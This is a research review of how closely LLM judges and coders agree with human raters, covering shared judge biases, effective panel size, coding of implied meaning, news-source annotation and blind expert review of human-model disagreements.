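Averaging the judges' scores brought them closer to people's, but on both subjective criteria the average of five judges was still further from the two-rater average than one held-out person's score was.

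| Criterion | Two judges | Five judges | Estimated limit for any number of judges | Held-out person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 55.5° | 51.2° | 50.0° | 56.4° |
| Hallucinations | 69.1° | 65.5° | 64.6° | 63.8° |
| Linguistic acceptability | 71.2° | 67.6° | 66.5° | 64.4° |

As a panel grows, the judges' separate errors cancel out and its average moves towards what the judges' scores have in common. On task quality, this shared part is close enough to the human scores for two judges to do better than one person. On the subjective criteria, the main pattern shared by the judges' scores is 64 to 66 degrees from the human scores, and the average of five judges is already close to that pattern.

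Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that no number of these judges would reach the human floor on the subjective criteria. This is less certain than the result for five judges. They assume that each added judge brings about 60% of the previous one's improvement, but under the usual formula for averages the improvements shrink more slowly. Applying that formula to their correlations gives limits of about 65.0 degrees for linguistic acceptability and 60.5 for hallucinations. A very large panel might therefore just miss the floor on linguistic acceptability and pass it on hallucinations.

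But one person is a low standard for an unlimited panel of judges. By the same reasoning, the average of very many people would be only about 43 degrees from the two-rater average on either subjective criterion. The judges' shared bias accounts for the difference between that angle and the panel's.

Judges also share errors on tasks with simpler answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the majority. The effective number of independent votes on a panel of k judges is

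n_eff = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, it is 2.18. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Ten people, treated as interchangeable, had 5.8 effective votes on the same task.

Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable answers to ambiguous items, where the majority label is doubtful. But the judges still had only 2.67 effective votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

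Choosing judges from different companies does not prevent shared errors. In Kohli's study, the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors each had judges from two different companies, and Mukherjee and colleagues found the same in a second dataset. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also finds that mixing model families does not make errors independent. Voting can't correct a bias that most of the judges share. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, each of three judges rejected more than half of the rubric items that people thought a research plan had met.

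### What training changed

Mukherjee and colleagues used the second dataset, which contains answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, to test whether training could correct the bias. The criteria were clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. Agreement was very low before training. The 14 judges' scores correlated 0.18 with one another on average and 0.09 with the human scores.

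The researchers trained three open models on human ratings and on human choices between pairs of answers. Training raised the standard deviation of the models' scores from about 0.32 to 1.08 times that of the human scores. The angle between the models' scores and the human scores stayed between 87 and 88 degrees. At most 3.5% of the change in the models' scores was in the direction of the human scores. The rest exaggerated the models' original preferences or moved their scores in ways unrelated to the human scores.

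The angle understates the improvement, because angles near 90 degrees change little when a low correlation rises. The average correlation with people rose from 0.08 to 0.13, a large relative gain but still very weak agreement. Training could also reduce agreement on individual criteria, as it did on completeness, where the correlation fell from 0.134 to 0.079.

Adding human-rated examples to the prompt worked better. Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages, reached 0.184 when the researchers trained it on human choices and showed it three rated examples with each task, compared with 0.123 for GPT-5.5 without examples. Sarvam-M also reached 0.184 with examples but no such training, so most of the gain probably came from the examples. But only versions that combined training with examples improved on all four criteria.

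None of these figures comes with a measure of how well people agree with each other on the same ratings. Fifteen people rated the health answers, but the published data do not identify who gave which score, so nobody can calculate their agreement from it. Mukherjee and colleagues compare the 0.184 with the 0.474 agreement between people on task quality, but those people rated different answers on a different criterion. If the health ratings were very noisy, even a good judge would have had a low correlation with them.

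### Disagreement among people as a warning sign

The human ratings alone separated the objective criterion from the subjective ones. Mukherjee and colleagues calculated a participation ratio for the three raters on each criterion in each of the three subject areas. The ratio is 1 when the raters' scores always rise and fall together and 3 when they are unrelated. It was 2.10 to 2.14 for task quality and 2.30 to 2.52 for the subjective criteria. Judges were further from people on the criteria with the higher ratios.

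The ratio largely restates how much the raters agree. For three raters whose scores have equal spread and who all correlate ρ with one another, it equals 3 / (1 + 2ρ²). Ordinary agreement between raters predicted the judges' angles at least as well as the ratio did. Some of the relationship between the ratio and the angles must also come from noise, which widens the angle for any judge, however good. Among the subjective criteria alone, the ratio did not predict where judges would do worse. A newsroom could use disagreement among its editors as a rough warning that a judge may do poorly on a criterion, but not to estimate how poorly.

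### Evidence against a general bias

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) reaches a more favorable conclusion about models. The three researchers coded 100 texts from each of 14 political-science studies, deciding for example whether a text used moral rhetoric, and gave 13 models the same written instructions. On the seven tasks where the researchers agreed most, their average Krippendorff's α was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an α of 0.47 to 0.64 with people. On the other seven, the researchers' α was 0.28, and the same models had an α of 0.29 to 0.44 with them.

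The models also disagreed with one another about three times as much on texts that divided the researchers as on texts where the researchers all agreed. Nakamura and colleagues infer that ambiguous texts and instructions cause much of the disagreement among both models and researchers. When they clarified one vague set of instructions, agreement among the researchers rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models' agreement with the researchers reached 0.54 to 0.64.

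The tasks differed in ways that may explain the contrast with the Indian data. Nakamura and colleagues used yes/no questions with detailed definitions, and their raters were doctoral students who had written the instructions with a model's help. Mukherjee and colleagues gave their judges short definitions of broad qualities, and their raters were community members whose standards those definitions may not have captured. Clearer instructions might therefore reduce what looks like a bias of the models.

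Models do not always agree with one another, either. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), models coded descriptions of rituals for six features, such as people moving in synchrony. The models agreed with one another less than human coders did on all six features, which suggests that many of the errors were specific to individual models.

Whether judges seem biased also depends on which people they are compared with. In Narayanan's study of news summaries, experts' and crowdworkers' ratings were nearly unrelated. Moving from the smallest judge to one 64 times larger raised the average correlation with experts from 0.13 to 0.55, but the correlation with crowdworkers never exceeded about 0.05. If the study had used only crowdworkers, the judges would have seemed to have a severe bias that persisted in larger models.

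### What carries over to diversity and forward-looking framing

Mukherjee and colleagues did not test diversity, forward-looking framing or news. Their contrast between objective and subjective criteria also relies on a single verifiable criterion, and having only three raters per answer limits what the study can show about how people differ. All five judges in the main comparison date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may do better, but He and colleagues found no consistent gain from Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5 over older judges on software texts.

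The study makes it plausible that the judges share a bias on the broadcasters' two abstract criteria, since editors' ratings were also less reliable on these than on the structural ones. It gives less support to the idea that judges miss what a text implies, because they did worst on linguistic acceptability, which depends on wording that is explicit in the text. Judges may lack a native speaker's sense of whether that wording sounds natural or awkward.

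The researchers' own examples from health advice are closer to the broadcasters' concerns. In one, a person asks how to complain about a local health centre that demands money from patients, and a model's answer gives the procedure in detail. The researchers argue that people would also want the answer to address the fear of retaliation and the person's dependence on the centre, neither of which the person mentioned. An editor assessing a story for diversity might pay similar attention to who has power over whom. But the researchers chose four such examples by hand to illustrate their argument, and did not measure how often judges overlook these concerns.

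They also say they cannot tell whether judges fail to detect the qualities people value or detect them but give them less weight. The second is at least possible, because in *JudgeProfile* (2026), judges that preferred different answers still agreed on 86% of judgments about the answers' individual attributes.

An analyst could run the same basic test on the broadcasters' published ratings by calculating, for each criterion, the average correlation between two models, between two editors, and between a model and an editor. If models and editors agreed on diversity much less than expected from the correlations within each group, the models would share a bias that noisy ratings could not explain. With only 30 articles, the test could detect a large bias but would probably miss a moderate one.

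## Coding studies of stated and implied meaning

Coding studies come closer to testing whether judges miss what a text implies than agreement scores for whole criteria do. In these studies, people and models label the same passages using a codebook that defines each label. A coder can apply some labels just by finding a word in the passage, while others require inferring what the speaker meant. If models have particular trouble with implied features, they should fall further behind people on labels that require more inference.

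### From naming devices to identifying trusted sources

*Decoding Complexity* (Kirsten, Buckmann and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on passages from German interviews with 47 people about digital security and privacy. Two people and the models labelled the internet-connected devices that interviewees used, the apps and services they used and why, and the sources they trusted for security advice. The researchers expected coders to find devices stated in the text, but to need interpretation to identify trusted sources. The models' figures below are for zero-shot prompts, which contain no worked examples.

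| Task | Average passage length | Labels in the codebook | Kappa between people | GPT-4's kappa with people | GPT-3.5's kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | 118 words | 18 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Apps and services | 274 words | 24 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Trusted sources | 469 words | 32 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.43 |

GPT-4 agreed with people much less as the tasks became harder, but people also agreed less with one another. GPT-4's agreement with people matched people's agreement with one another on devices, but was 0.08 lower on apps and 0.07 lower on trusted sources, the task that needed the most interpretation. The gap between models and people widened for GPT-4 only between devices and apps, and for GPT-3.5 only when its prompt included examples, although Kirsten and colleagues describe it as widening with complexity.

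The tasks differ in passage length and number of labels as well as in how much a coder has to infer. The passages about trusted sources were four times as long as those about devices, and their codebook had almost twice as many labels. A coder who reads 469 words with 32 labels in mind has more chances to overlook something, even if the passage states everything outright.

GPT-4's disadvantage may be larger than measured on every task, because the researchers compared the two people with each other but compared each model with final labels that combined both people's work.

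### What a few examples change

In *Qualitative Coding with GPT-4*, Liu, Zambrano and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 decide whether each text belonged to each of 34 categories, and tried to measure what made some categories hard. The texts were lines spoken by algebra tutors, observations by pupils exploring planets in Minecraft, and changes that novice programmers made to their code.

Eleven experienced researchers rated the definitions of the ten tutoring categories from 1 to 5 on clarity, concreteness, objectivity, granularity (how fine the detail is) and specificity (how distinct the category is from the others). When GPT-4 saw only a definition, its agreement with people, measured by kappa, had a rank correlation of 0.50 with clarity, 0.24 with objectivity and 0.15 with concreteness. With ten categories, a rank correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, so these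 figures are weak evidence that any of these qualities affects agreement.

Liu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 had the most difficulty with the categories that people found hard. In the programming data, for example, two people reached a kappa of 0.48 on whether a change affected the body of an "if" statement, and GPT-4 reached 0.12. In the tutoring data, the relationship depended on the prompt. When GPT-4 was given only definitions, the published kappas imply a rank correlation of 0.94 between its agreement with people and the people's initial agreement with each other. With the best prompt for each category, the correlation was close to zero.

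The "direct instruction" category shows how a prompt could make so much difference. It covers giving information or demonstrating a method without immediate student participation. Given only this definition, GPT-4 recognised "So we got X minus three equals six" as instruction but missed "You want to get another six", where the instruction is implied. Every line it chose was correct, but it found only 6% of the direct instruction lines. Adding three annotated examples to the prompt raised that share to 71%. Kappa rose from 0.11 to 0.79, although the other published figures imply a kappa nearer 0.69.

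GPT-4 could therefore recognise many more cases once examples showed how broadly people applied the category. The two coders had also disagreed at first, with a kappa of 0.24, and settled the correct labels through discussion. Neither they nor the model could tell from the definition alone which lines counted. Much of the model's low score with that definition came from not knowing what the coders had decided, rather than from an inability to recognise implied meaning.

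The definition-only prompt also left out context. GPT-4 saw one line at a time, so it labelled a tutor's "How you doing over there" as a greeting. People knew the lesson was already under way and labelled the line as a check on the student's attention. In the programming data, GPT-4 saw only the lines that had changed. It reached a kappa of 0.10 on whether a change was inside the body of a function, compared with 0.79 between people. Identifying the function can require lines elsewhere in the program, so this result is weak evidence of how well the model interprets what it reads.

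Two tutoring categories give some support to the idea that models have their own difficulty with abstract categories. "Clarification" and "feedback" were rated the least concrete, and they were the only two where GPT-4 never reached a kappa of 0.70. People had agreed on them relatively well, at 0.72 and 0.66. But GPT-4 made some of its errors on feedback by giving too much weight to a visible word. It counted every "Perfect" as feedback, even when the tutor seemed to be using it as filler.

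### Interpreting what a speaker meant

In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied a judge that scored interpretations instead of labelling texts. They divided interviews with eight mathematics teachers into 712 excerpts. Five models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each wrote one sentence per excerpt about what the speaker was trying to express. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged all the sentences, and three people rated each sentence in a sample of 60.

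In one excerpt, the interviewer responds to a teacher with "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot". A model interpreted this as astonishment at how much the teacher had described. People rated the interpretation 4.89 out of 5 on average. The LLM judge's faithfulness score was equivalent to 2, because the interpretation added information that was "not explicitly stated".

The speaker does not name an emotion, but "oh my god" is strong evidence of one, so the judge's reason fits Mel and Noir's suggestion that models give too little credit to implied features. But the judge and the people were also scoring different qualities. The people's rubric gave credit for capturing "implied intentions", while the judge's faithfulness score depended on whether a sentence stayed grounded in the context and avoided unsupported information. The people could read the surrounding transcript, but the paper does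 not specify whether the judge could.

The judge also gave high scores to interpretations that people found weak. One interpretation described a speaker who said "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay" as having extensive experience as an educator. People gave it 2.22, while the judge gave it the equivalent of 5 and called it faithful. Han and colleagues think the judge rewarded a superficial match in topic. But the quoted words don't mention extensive experience, so a consistently literal judge should have marked this interpretation down too.

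In a third case, people rated the sentence "The interviewee discusses professional development" 2.44 because the speaker was only acknowledging a change of topic. The judge gave it full marks for correctness because it found that the sentence accurately summarised the speaker's point. The judge rewarded the sentence for having the right form, while people wanted a description of what the speaker was doing in the conversation.

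The researchers chose these examples because the scores differed most, so the examples do not show how often a judge is too literal. Giving the judge and the people the same rubric and transcript would better test whether the judge misses implied meaning.

### Which inferences people accept

In *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026) compared people and models on the inferences themselves. GPT-4o mini and Mistral Large 2 read 30 short passages and listed what each stated and implied. For the Harbour Street news item, such a list might include "the council decided to close the clinic" as stated and "some patients will find the hospital hard to reach" as implied. The models then reviewed their inferences and discarded any that seemed unsupported. People marked items from these lists as factual, deducible or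 wrong, and added anything they thought was missing.

People accepted most of the statements the models listed but added many of their own. The models were more cautious than people about drawing inferences from the half of the passages that described social situations, and less cautious about the other half, which were shorter and more factual.

These results are some of the best support for the idea that models miss implied features. News about neglected communities often describes social situations, and an overly cautious judge would miss hardship or exclusion that readers infer. However, university students assessed the social passages and paid online workers assessed the factual ones, so the reversal may partly reflect differences between the two groups of readers.

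The caution in this study depended on the prompt as well as the models. De Santis and colleagues showed the models when to discard an inference by giving examples of acceptable and unacceptable ones. More permissive examples might have led the same models to keep more inferences.

### Guidelines that leave implied meaning undecided

Human annotators, like LLMs, need to know whether implied meaning counts. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026), 24 linguistics students labelled evaluative language in TED talks, with two students assigned to each talk. They labelled it as affect (feelings), judgement (assessments of people's behaviour or character) or appreciation (assessments of things and events). A more experienced linguist labelled 440 of the sentences as a reference.

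The guidelines told students to consider the overall meaning of each sentence, but did not specify whether to look for explicit evaluation, implied evaluation or both. One speaker said, "You just tend to remember the occasional miss, you do." Two students labelled this sentence differently, and both labels are defensible under the guidelines. One chose judgement, presumably because the sentence implies a criticism of the person, and the other chose appreciation, perhaps because it describes an event, the miss.

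The table gives average values of Krippendorff's α.

| Raters | Affect | Judgement | Appreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two students | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Two students and the linguist | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3 30B and the linguist | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and the linguist | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Mistral Large and the linguist | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

The models agreed with the linguist more than the students did in all three categories. The students' row includes their disagreement with each other, but removing it would probably not change the result. The students are a low standard for comparison, because none was a native English speaker and many had little experience with the task. The researchers also chose the models' prompt by testing versions against the linguist's labels, although they excluded the sentences used in that testing from the final comparison.

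The study can't show whether models did worse on implied evaluation, because nobody recorded which labels relied on explicit wording and which on inference. Imamovic and colleagues recommend that future guidelines specify which kind to label, and that coders mark the words that led them to each label. If newsroom editors had likewise marked the sentences that earned each diversity point, Mel and Noir could have checked whether the models missed points that depended on inference.

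### What a story reveals about its sources

A judge can credit a story for including under-reported communities only if it can tell who is speaking and which communities they belong to. *Measuring Large Language Models Capacity to Annotate Journalistic Sourcing* (Vincent, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six models could tell who is speaking in 34 news stories, which contained 557 statements attributed to sources. The models had to find each statement, classify its source as one of five types, such as a named person or a document, and copy the words that explained why the source was in the story.

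Gemini 1.5 Pro found 76.6% of the statements, more than any other model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly identified the type of source for 88.5% of the statements it found. These two models outperformed the others at explaining why a source was included, but both scored only about 35%.

That explanation matters for diversity because it often contains a person's lived experience. In one story about crowded airports, an airline had removed a passenger from an overbooked flight. Claude recorded where she lived and studied but left out the flight, which the story mentioned in the same sentence. Gemini included it. Claude failed to select the fact that made her experience relevant, even though the text stated it rather than implying it.

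The low score also comes partly from how the researchers divided the answers. Models sometimes put a person's job title in the space for the explanation. When Vincent and colleagues combined titles with explanations, the best score rose to about 50%.

*Don't quote me on that* (2021) describes a pre-chatbot system that classified named news sources by affiliation and role with 80% accuracy. It could distinguish a government official from an academic, a distinction that news stories usually make clear. But a story can give someone's job without mentioning their ethnicity, disability or sexuality.

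Even gender is often unclear. In *Gender and Prestige Bias in Coronavirus News Reporting* (2023), software that guesses gender from names could not identify the gender of 36.8% of the speakers it found. After the researchers labelled some of the most frequently mentioned people by hand, 26.4% of the extracted sentences still contained nobody whose gender they could identify. Pronouns in the surrounding text might have settled some of these cases, but a name is weaker evidence of ethnicity than of gender, and usually no evidence of disability.

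A story can establish that someone belongs to a community directly or through context. One of Vincent and colleagues' articles, about a Vermont law against race-based hair discrimination, quotes a student who remembers another girl grabbing her hair. The quoted passage does not mention the student's race, but a reader could infer it from the subject of the law and her role in an anti-racism group. A judge that looked only for named groups next to quotations would miss it.

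The text of other stories may not contain enough information for anyone to judge diversity. Suppose a report on rising rents quotes a deaf tenant without mentioning that she is deaf. An editor who had seen the story's video, or who knew the tenant, might credit the story for diversity. A model that read only a translation of the text could not reasonably do so, and guessing from her name or address would mean relying on a stereotype.

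Diversity scores could therefore be low because a model misses an inference, overlooks a stated fact or lacks information that the editors have. Vincent and colleagues did not ask models to identify ethnicity or disability, so their results do not show which cause is most common.

### Explicit markers and implied outlook

Detecting references to the future is easier to automate than recognising what the broadcasters call "forward looking". Many sentences about the future contain markers such as "will", "plans to" or a date. But a sentence can refer to the future without them, and the broadcasters' criterion rewards constructive responses to problems, which may already have happened. Four invented sentences show the difference:

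| Sentence | Explicit future marker | About the future | Constructive response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council will close the clinic in March. | Yes | Yes | No |
| The reservoir has three weeks of water left. | No | Yes | No |
| Since the city insulated its social housing, heating bills have fallen by a third. | No | No | Yes |
| The city will insulate another 2,000 homes, starting with the coldest. | Yes | Yes | Yes |

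Under the broadcasters' definition, a judge that searched for "will" would wrongly credit the clinic's closure and miss the fall in heating bills. A judge that inferred very well what might happen next could still be wrong about the heating bills, because that sentence describes a past success.

In *Detecting Future-related Contexts of Entity Mentions*, Prashar, Shukla and Jatowt (2025) tested whether models could recognise references to the future without explicit markers. They collected 19,540 sentences about people, places and organisations from Wikipedia, about half of them related to the future. Before giving the sentences to language models, they masked dates, phrases such as "plans to" and modal verbs that signal intent.

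With no examples, Llama 3 classified 75.9% of the sentences correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. Five examples raised this to 77.9%, and training on the dataset raised it to 93.4%. The researchers did not test the language models on unmasked sentences, so the results do not show how much accuracy depends on explicit markers. If a visible placeholder replaced "plans to", a trained model could also have learned to treat the placeholder as a clue that the sentence was about the future.

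Another model, trained on 6,800 sentences that people had labelled, produced most of the labels. New sentences were kept only if this model classified them with at least 70% confidence, which probably removed many of the ambiguous cases that would be most useful for studying implied meaning. When two people checked 2,000 of the labels, the kappa between people and the model was 0.76, equivalent to about 88% agreement on a balanced sample. Llama 3's 93.4% is higher than the labels' agreement with people, which shows that Llama 3 learned to reproduce the labels, including some of their errors.

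Prashar and colleagues still provide evidence that a model can often recognise a future reference from the rest of a sentence. They did not test whether it can recognise a constructive response. The broadcasters' separate Constructive News Algorithm addresses that question more directly, but its published accuracy figure does not distinguish stated solutions from implied ones.

### Judging possible futures

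*Deriving Strategic Market Insights with Large Language Models* (Ong, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared a judge with people on texts explicitly about possible futures. Models generated these texts, which the study calls forward counterfactuals, from headlines about financial events. Each text described what might happen next, with one version describing a risk and another an opportunity. GPT-4o judged each one on two yes/no criteria, and people with research experience in finance assessed a random sample of 500.

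A text meets the forward-compatibility criterion if the new development it describes could plausibly follow from the headline without contradicting it. For example, if a headline reports that a company is leaving a market, a text in which the company expands in that market would fail. A text meets the directionality criterion if it describes a clear and meaningful improvement or deterioration in market conditions. The change must be substantial, make economic sense, affect more than the company involved and have financial consequences.

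The judge agreed with people on 89.6% of the texts for forward-compatibility and 81.4% for directionality. Ong and colleagues do not correct these figures for chance. Across all the methods in the study, the judge passed an average of about 62% of texts on forward-compatibility and 52% on directionality. If the 500 texts were typical and people passed similar shares of them, chance-corrected agreement (kappa) would be about 0.78 and 0.63. The researchers do not report how often people agreed with one another, so the judge's lower agreement on directionality could mean that the criterion is harder for everyone.

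This is encouraging evidence that judges can assess future developments, but the texts stated those developments. The judge had to decide whether a described future was plausible, which is easier than noticing that an article about a closed clinic implies something about future savings.

The judge and the people also had different instructions about implied meaning. For opportunities, the judge's directionality prompt excluded "vague, implied, or unsubstantiated benefits", and its prompt for risks excluded implied harms. The people's guidelines had no such rule. Suppose a text reported that a central bank had unexpectedly cut interest rates but left readers to infer that borrowing would become cheaper. A person could accept this as an opportunity, while the judge's prompt would support rejecting it even if the judge inferred the benefit.

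The forward-compatibility instructions also differed. The guidelines for people required a logical connection to the original event, while the judge's prompt required only a development that could plausibly happen afterwards. Agreement was still high, perhaps because few texts introduced unrelated events. A difference between guidelines lowers agreement only when the texts include cases that the guidelines treat differently. Testing whether such a difference affects agreement on directionality would require comparing texts that state a benefit with texts that only imply one, then repeating the comparison without the rule against implied benefits.

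## Blind expert review of human and machine disagreements

Agreement studies usually treat the human score as correct, so every disagreement counts against the judge. According to Nakamura and colleagues, the model may be wrong, the person may be wrong, or the text and the instructions may allow both answers. Suppose an editor gives the Harbour Street item a 2 for diversity and a model gives it a 0. The gap is two points in all three cases, so no measure of agreement can show which case applies.

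An expert can help settle a disagreement between a person and an LLM judge by comparing their answers without knowing which is the person's. In 2026, researchers at the University of Washington tried this with messages that educators had sent to an AI platform for schools.

### Agreement on 72 codes

Three trained coders and five models labelled 2,560 messages using 72 codes, such as grading, lesson planning and special education, and a message could have several codes. The average Jaccard overlap was 0.52 between two people and 0.30 between a person and a model. Part of the gap could reflect differences between the messages, because the human figure comes from 284 messages that more than one person coded and the human-model figure comes from 2,210.

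The researchers sorted the codes into three tiers by the overlap between people and models.

| Overlap between people and models | Number of codes | What the codes require | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.4 | 8 | Noticing concrete wording | Grading (0.63), feedback to students (0.57) |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | About 30 | Some inference from recognisable wording | English skills, unit planning |
| Below 0.2 | About 35 | Inferring intent or recognising a teaching pattern | Non-educational (0.05), professional development needs (0.03) |

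This resembles the broadcasters' pattern, but the third column is the researchers' own reading of the tiers, and nobody seems to have separately rated how much inference each code needs. Deciding that a message is not about education seems to need little insight into teaching, but the overlap of 0.05 suggests that people and models differed on what counts as being about education.

GPT-4o behaved like the strict models in the broadcasters' study. It gave no code to 40.7% of messages, compared with 2.2% for people, and found only 27% of the codes that people assigned. But Gemini Flash, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus each assigned more codes per message than people did.

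Of the codes that people assigned, 32% were not assigned by any model. An agreement study would count all of these as misses by the models, although some could be mistakes by the people.

### What the expert preferred

An independent expert in the field compared 855 pairs of code sets without knowing their sources. Of these, 555 paired a person's codes with a model's, and the rest paired two people or two models. The expert could also answer that both sets were adequate or that neither was.

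The expert chose a winner in 515 of the human-model pairs and preferred the person's codes in 265 of them, or 51.5%. If the expert had no overall preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 54% of the time (p = 0.537). The 95% confidence interval, 47.0% to 55.9%, rules out a large preference for the person's codes but not a small one.

The near-tie hides large differences between models.

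| Model | Average overlap with people | Share of decisive comparisons won against people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.32 | 58.8% |
| Gemini Flash | 0.34 | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.33 | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 39.8% |
| Claude Haiku | 0.28 | 37.3% |

No single model's result would pass the stricter threshold often used for five tests. But together, differences this large between the models would be unlikely by chance (p is about 0.003 if the comparisons were independent). The overall tie also depends on which models the researchers included. Without GPT-4o and Claude Haiku, the remaining models would have won 55% of the decisive comparisons.

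The three models that overlapped most with people also won the most comparisons, so agreement still indicated which models were better. But it was a misleading way to compare models with people. Claude Opus had an overlap of 0.32 with people, far below the 0.52 between people, yet the expert preferred its codes at least as often as the human codes.

The researchers also ranked all eight coders with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each coder a strength β and estimates the chance that the expert prefers coder i to coder j:

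P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ))

Claude Opus had the highest strength, 0.351, followed by the best human coder at 0.288. By the formula, the expert would prefer Claude Opus to that person about 52% of the time, nearly a tie. GPT-4o came last at −0.524, so the expert would prefer Claude Opus to it about 71% of the time. The choice of model therefore mattered much more than whether the best model or the best person did the coding.

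### Where people and models each did better

The researchers also examined contested codes, which appeared in only one of the two sets. For example, a teacher might write, "Same water-cycle worksheet please, but start the sentences for my Tuesday group." One coder might infer that the teacher wants extra support for pupils at a lower level and add the code "tiered scaffolding". If the other coder did not, the expert's choice between the sets would count for or against that code.

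The table shows how often the expert preferred the set containing the contested code. The two figures in a row don't have to add up to 100%, because they come from different comparisons.

| Contested code | When a person applied it | When a model applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered scaffolding | 86% | 27% |
| Generating summative assessments (tests of what pupils have learned) | 75% | 21% |
| Multimedia use for instruction | 71% | 35% |
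| Inquiry and deep questions | 23% | 65% |
| Research and source analysis | 33% | 62% |
| English language arts skills | 30% | 61% |

Tiered scaffolding is one of 15 codes on which the expert clearly preferred the human reading. The researchers say that these codes depend on teaching intent that a message implies without stating. When a person applied tiered scaffolding and the machine did not, the expert usually agreed that it belonged. This is some of the best evidence for Mel and Noir's explanation, because the expert did not know which readings were human.

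Besides missing implied intent, the models inferred intentions that the expert did not accept. When a model applied tiered scaffolding, the expert usually preferred the set without it, and the researchers describe the models as overusing such codes. A judge that only overlooked implied features would apply these codes too rarely, but would usually be right when it did.

On 12 other codes, the expert preferred the models' reading. One was "Inquiry and deep questions", where the overlap between people and models was only 0.15. That puts it in the tier that the researchers say requires inferring intent or recognising teaching patterns. Here the expert usually thought the models had recognised something the people had missed. The researchers suggest the coders may have lost attention over so many messages, applied the codes too cautiously or had blind spots.

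People could also agree with one another on a reading that the expert rejected. Their overlap was 0.48 on English language arts skills and 0.50 on planning an entire lesson, close to their overall average. But the expert endorsed the lesson-planning code 56% of the time when a model applied it and 32% when a person did. If two coders both wrongly omit a code, their agreement raises the human ceiling, and a judge that correctly includes the code scores below it.

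### How much one expert can settle

The code-level results are much less certain than the overall result. The median code had only 18 contested comparisons. If the expert endorsed a code in 12 of 18 cases, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 44% to 84%. The 86% and 27% for tiered scaffolding could come from six of seven cases and three of eleven. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 20, and the researchers compared dozens of codes, so some of the 27 codes in the two groups are probably there by chance.

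The expert also chose between whole sets of codes, so a code could gain or lose credit because of another code in the same set. The reported figures have small inconsistencies too. The researchers report endorsement data for 74 codes, although the codebook has 72, and they list unit planning both among codes with an overlap of 0.2 to 0.4 and among codes above 0.4.

All the preferences came from one person using one codebook, and the researchers acknowledge that another expert might have sided with the human coders. Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025), in *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, show how much the choice of expert could matter. Cognitive distortions are biased patterns of thought, such as concluding from one failed interview that you will never get a job. Sharma and colleagues took 101 texts on which GPT-4 and the original annotators disagreed, and asked three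 psychology experts to choose between the labels without knowing their source.

Each expert divided their choices almost evenly between the human labels and GPT-4's. But one expert rejected both labels for 45% of the texts, while the others did so for 5% and 9%. Agreement among the three was only 0.20 on a chance-corrected scale. A review by a single expert would have suggested either that both labels were often wrong or that at least one was nearly always acceptable, depending on the expert.

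Many of those texts described events or feelings without stating the writer's thoughts. Sharma and colleagues note that a therapist would normally ask more questions before identifying a distortion. Hiding the source of a label prevents favoritism, but reviewers still don't have the evidence missing from the text. Both labels may then be reasonable, which is the rating indeterminacy that Guerdan and colleagues describe.

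Many disagreements over the political-science texts that Nakamura and colleagues coded may be of this kind. In their seven more reliable tasks, the models matched a held-out researcher on about 89% of texts where the other two researchers agreed and 66% where they did not.

Reviews that reveal the source of each label are harder to interpret. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two of the paper's authors rechecked labels in datasets for detecting made-up claims. They saw the original label and two models' reasons for their own labels. If the two authors still disagreed after discussion, the final label was the majority among their own two labels, the original label and the two models' labels. The models' reasons could sway the reviewers, and in these unresolved cases the models also supplied two of the five votes on whether they were right.

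### Agreement and repeatability without validity

A score is valid if it measures the quality it is supposed to measure. Researchers often have evidence only that the judge gives the same score when asked again, or that it agrees with people. This evidence is weaker because a judge can do both and still give invalid scores.

A judge can be repeatable for reasons unrelated to quality, as it would be if it gave every article a 2 for diversity. *Reliability without Validity* found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had repeatability above 0.95 (where 1 is perfect) when comparing two chatbot answers, yet their choices depended heavily on which answer came first. Every pair appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have chosen each position half the time. Qwen chose one of the positions about 69% of the time.

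*Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) gives an example closer to the problem of implied meaning. Qwen3.5 scored 348 submissions to a European Commission consultation on regulating AI for concern about safety, concern about rights and support for explainable AI. The writers had also answered a survey. The scores barely changed across five runs (ICC above 0.99), but they correlated only 0.03 with the survey answers on safety, 0.18 on rights and 0.10 on explainability.

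The prompt asked whether the text talked about safety risks, so the model looked for explicit mentions. The survey instead asked how concerned the respondent was. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina note that European regulatory writing often expresses concern through procedural or precautionary language, which such a prompt may miss.

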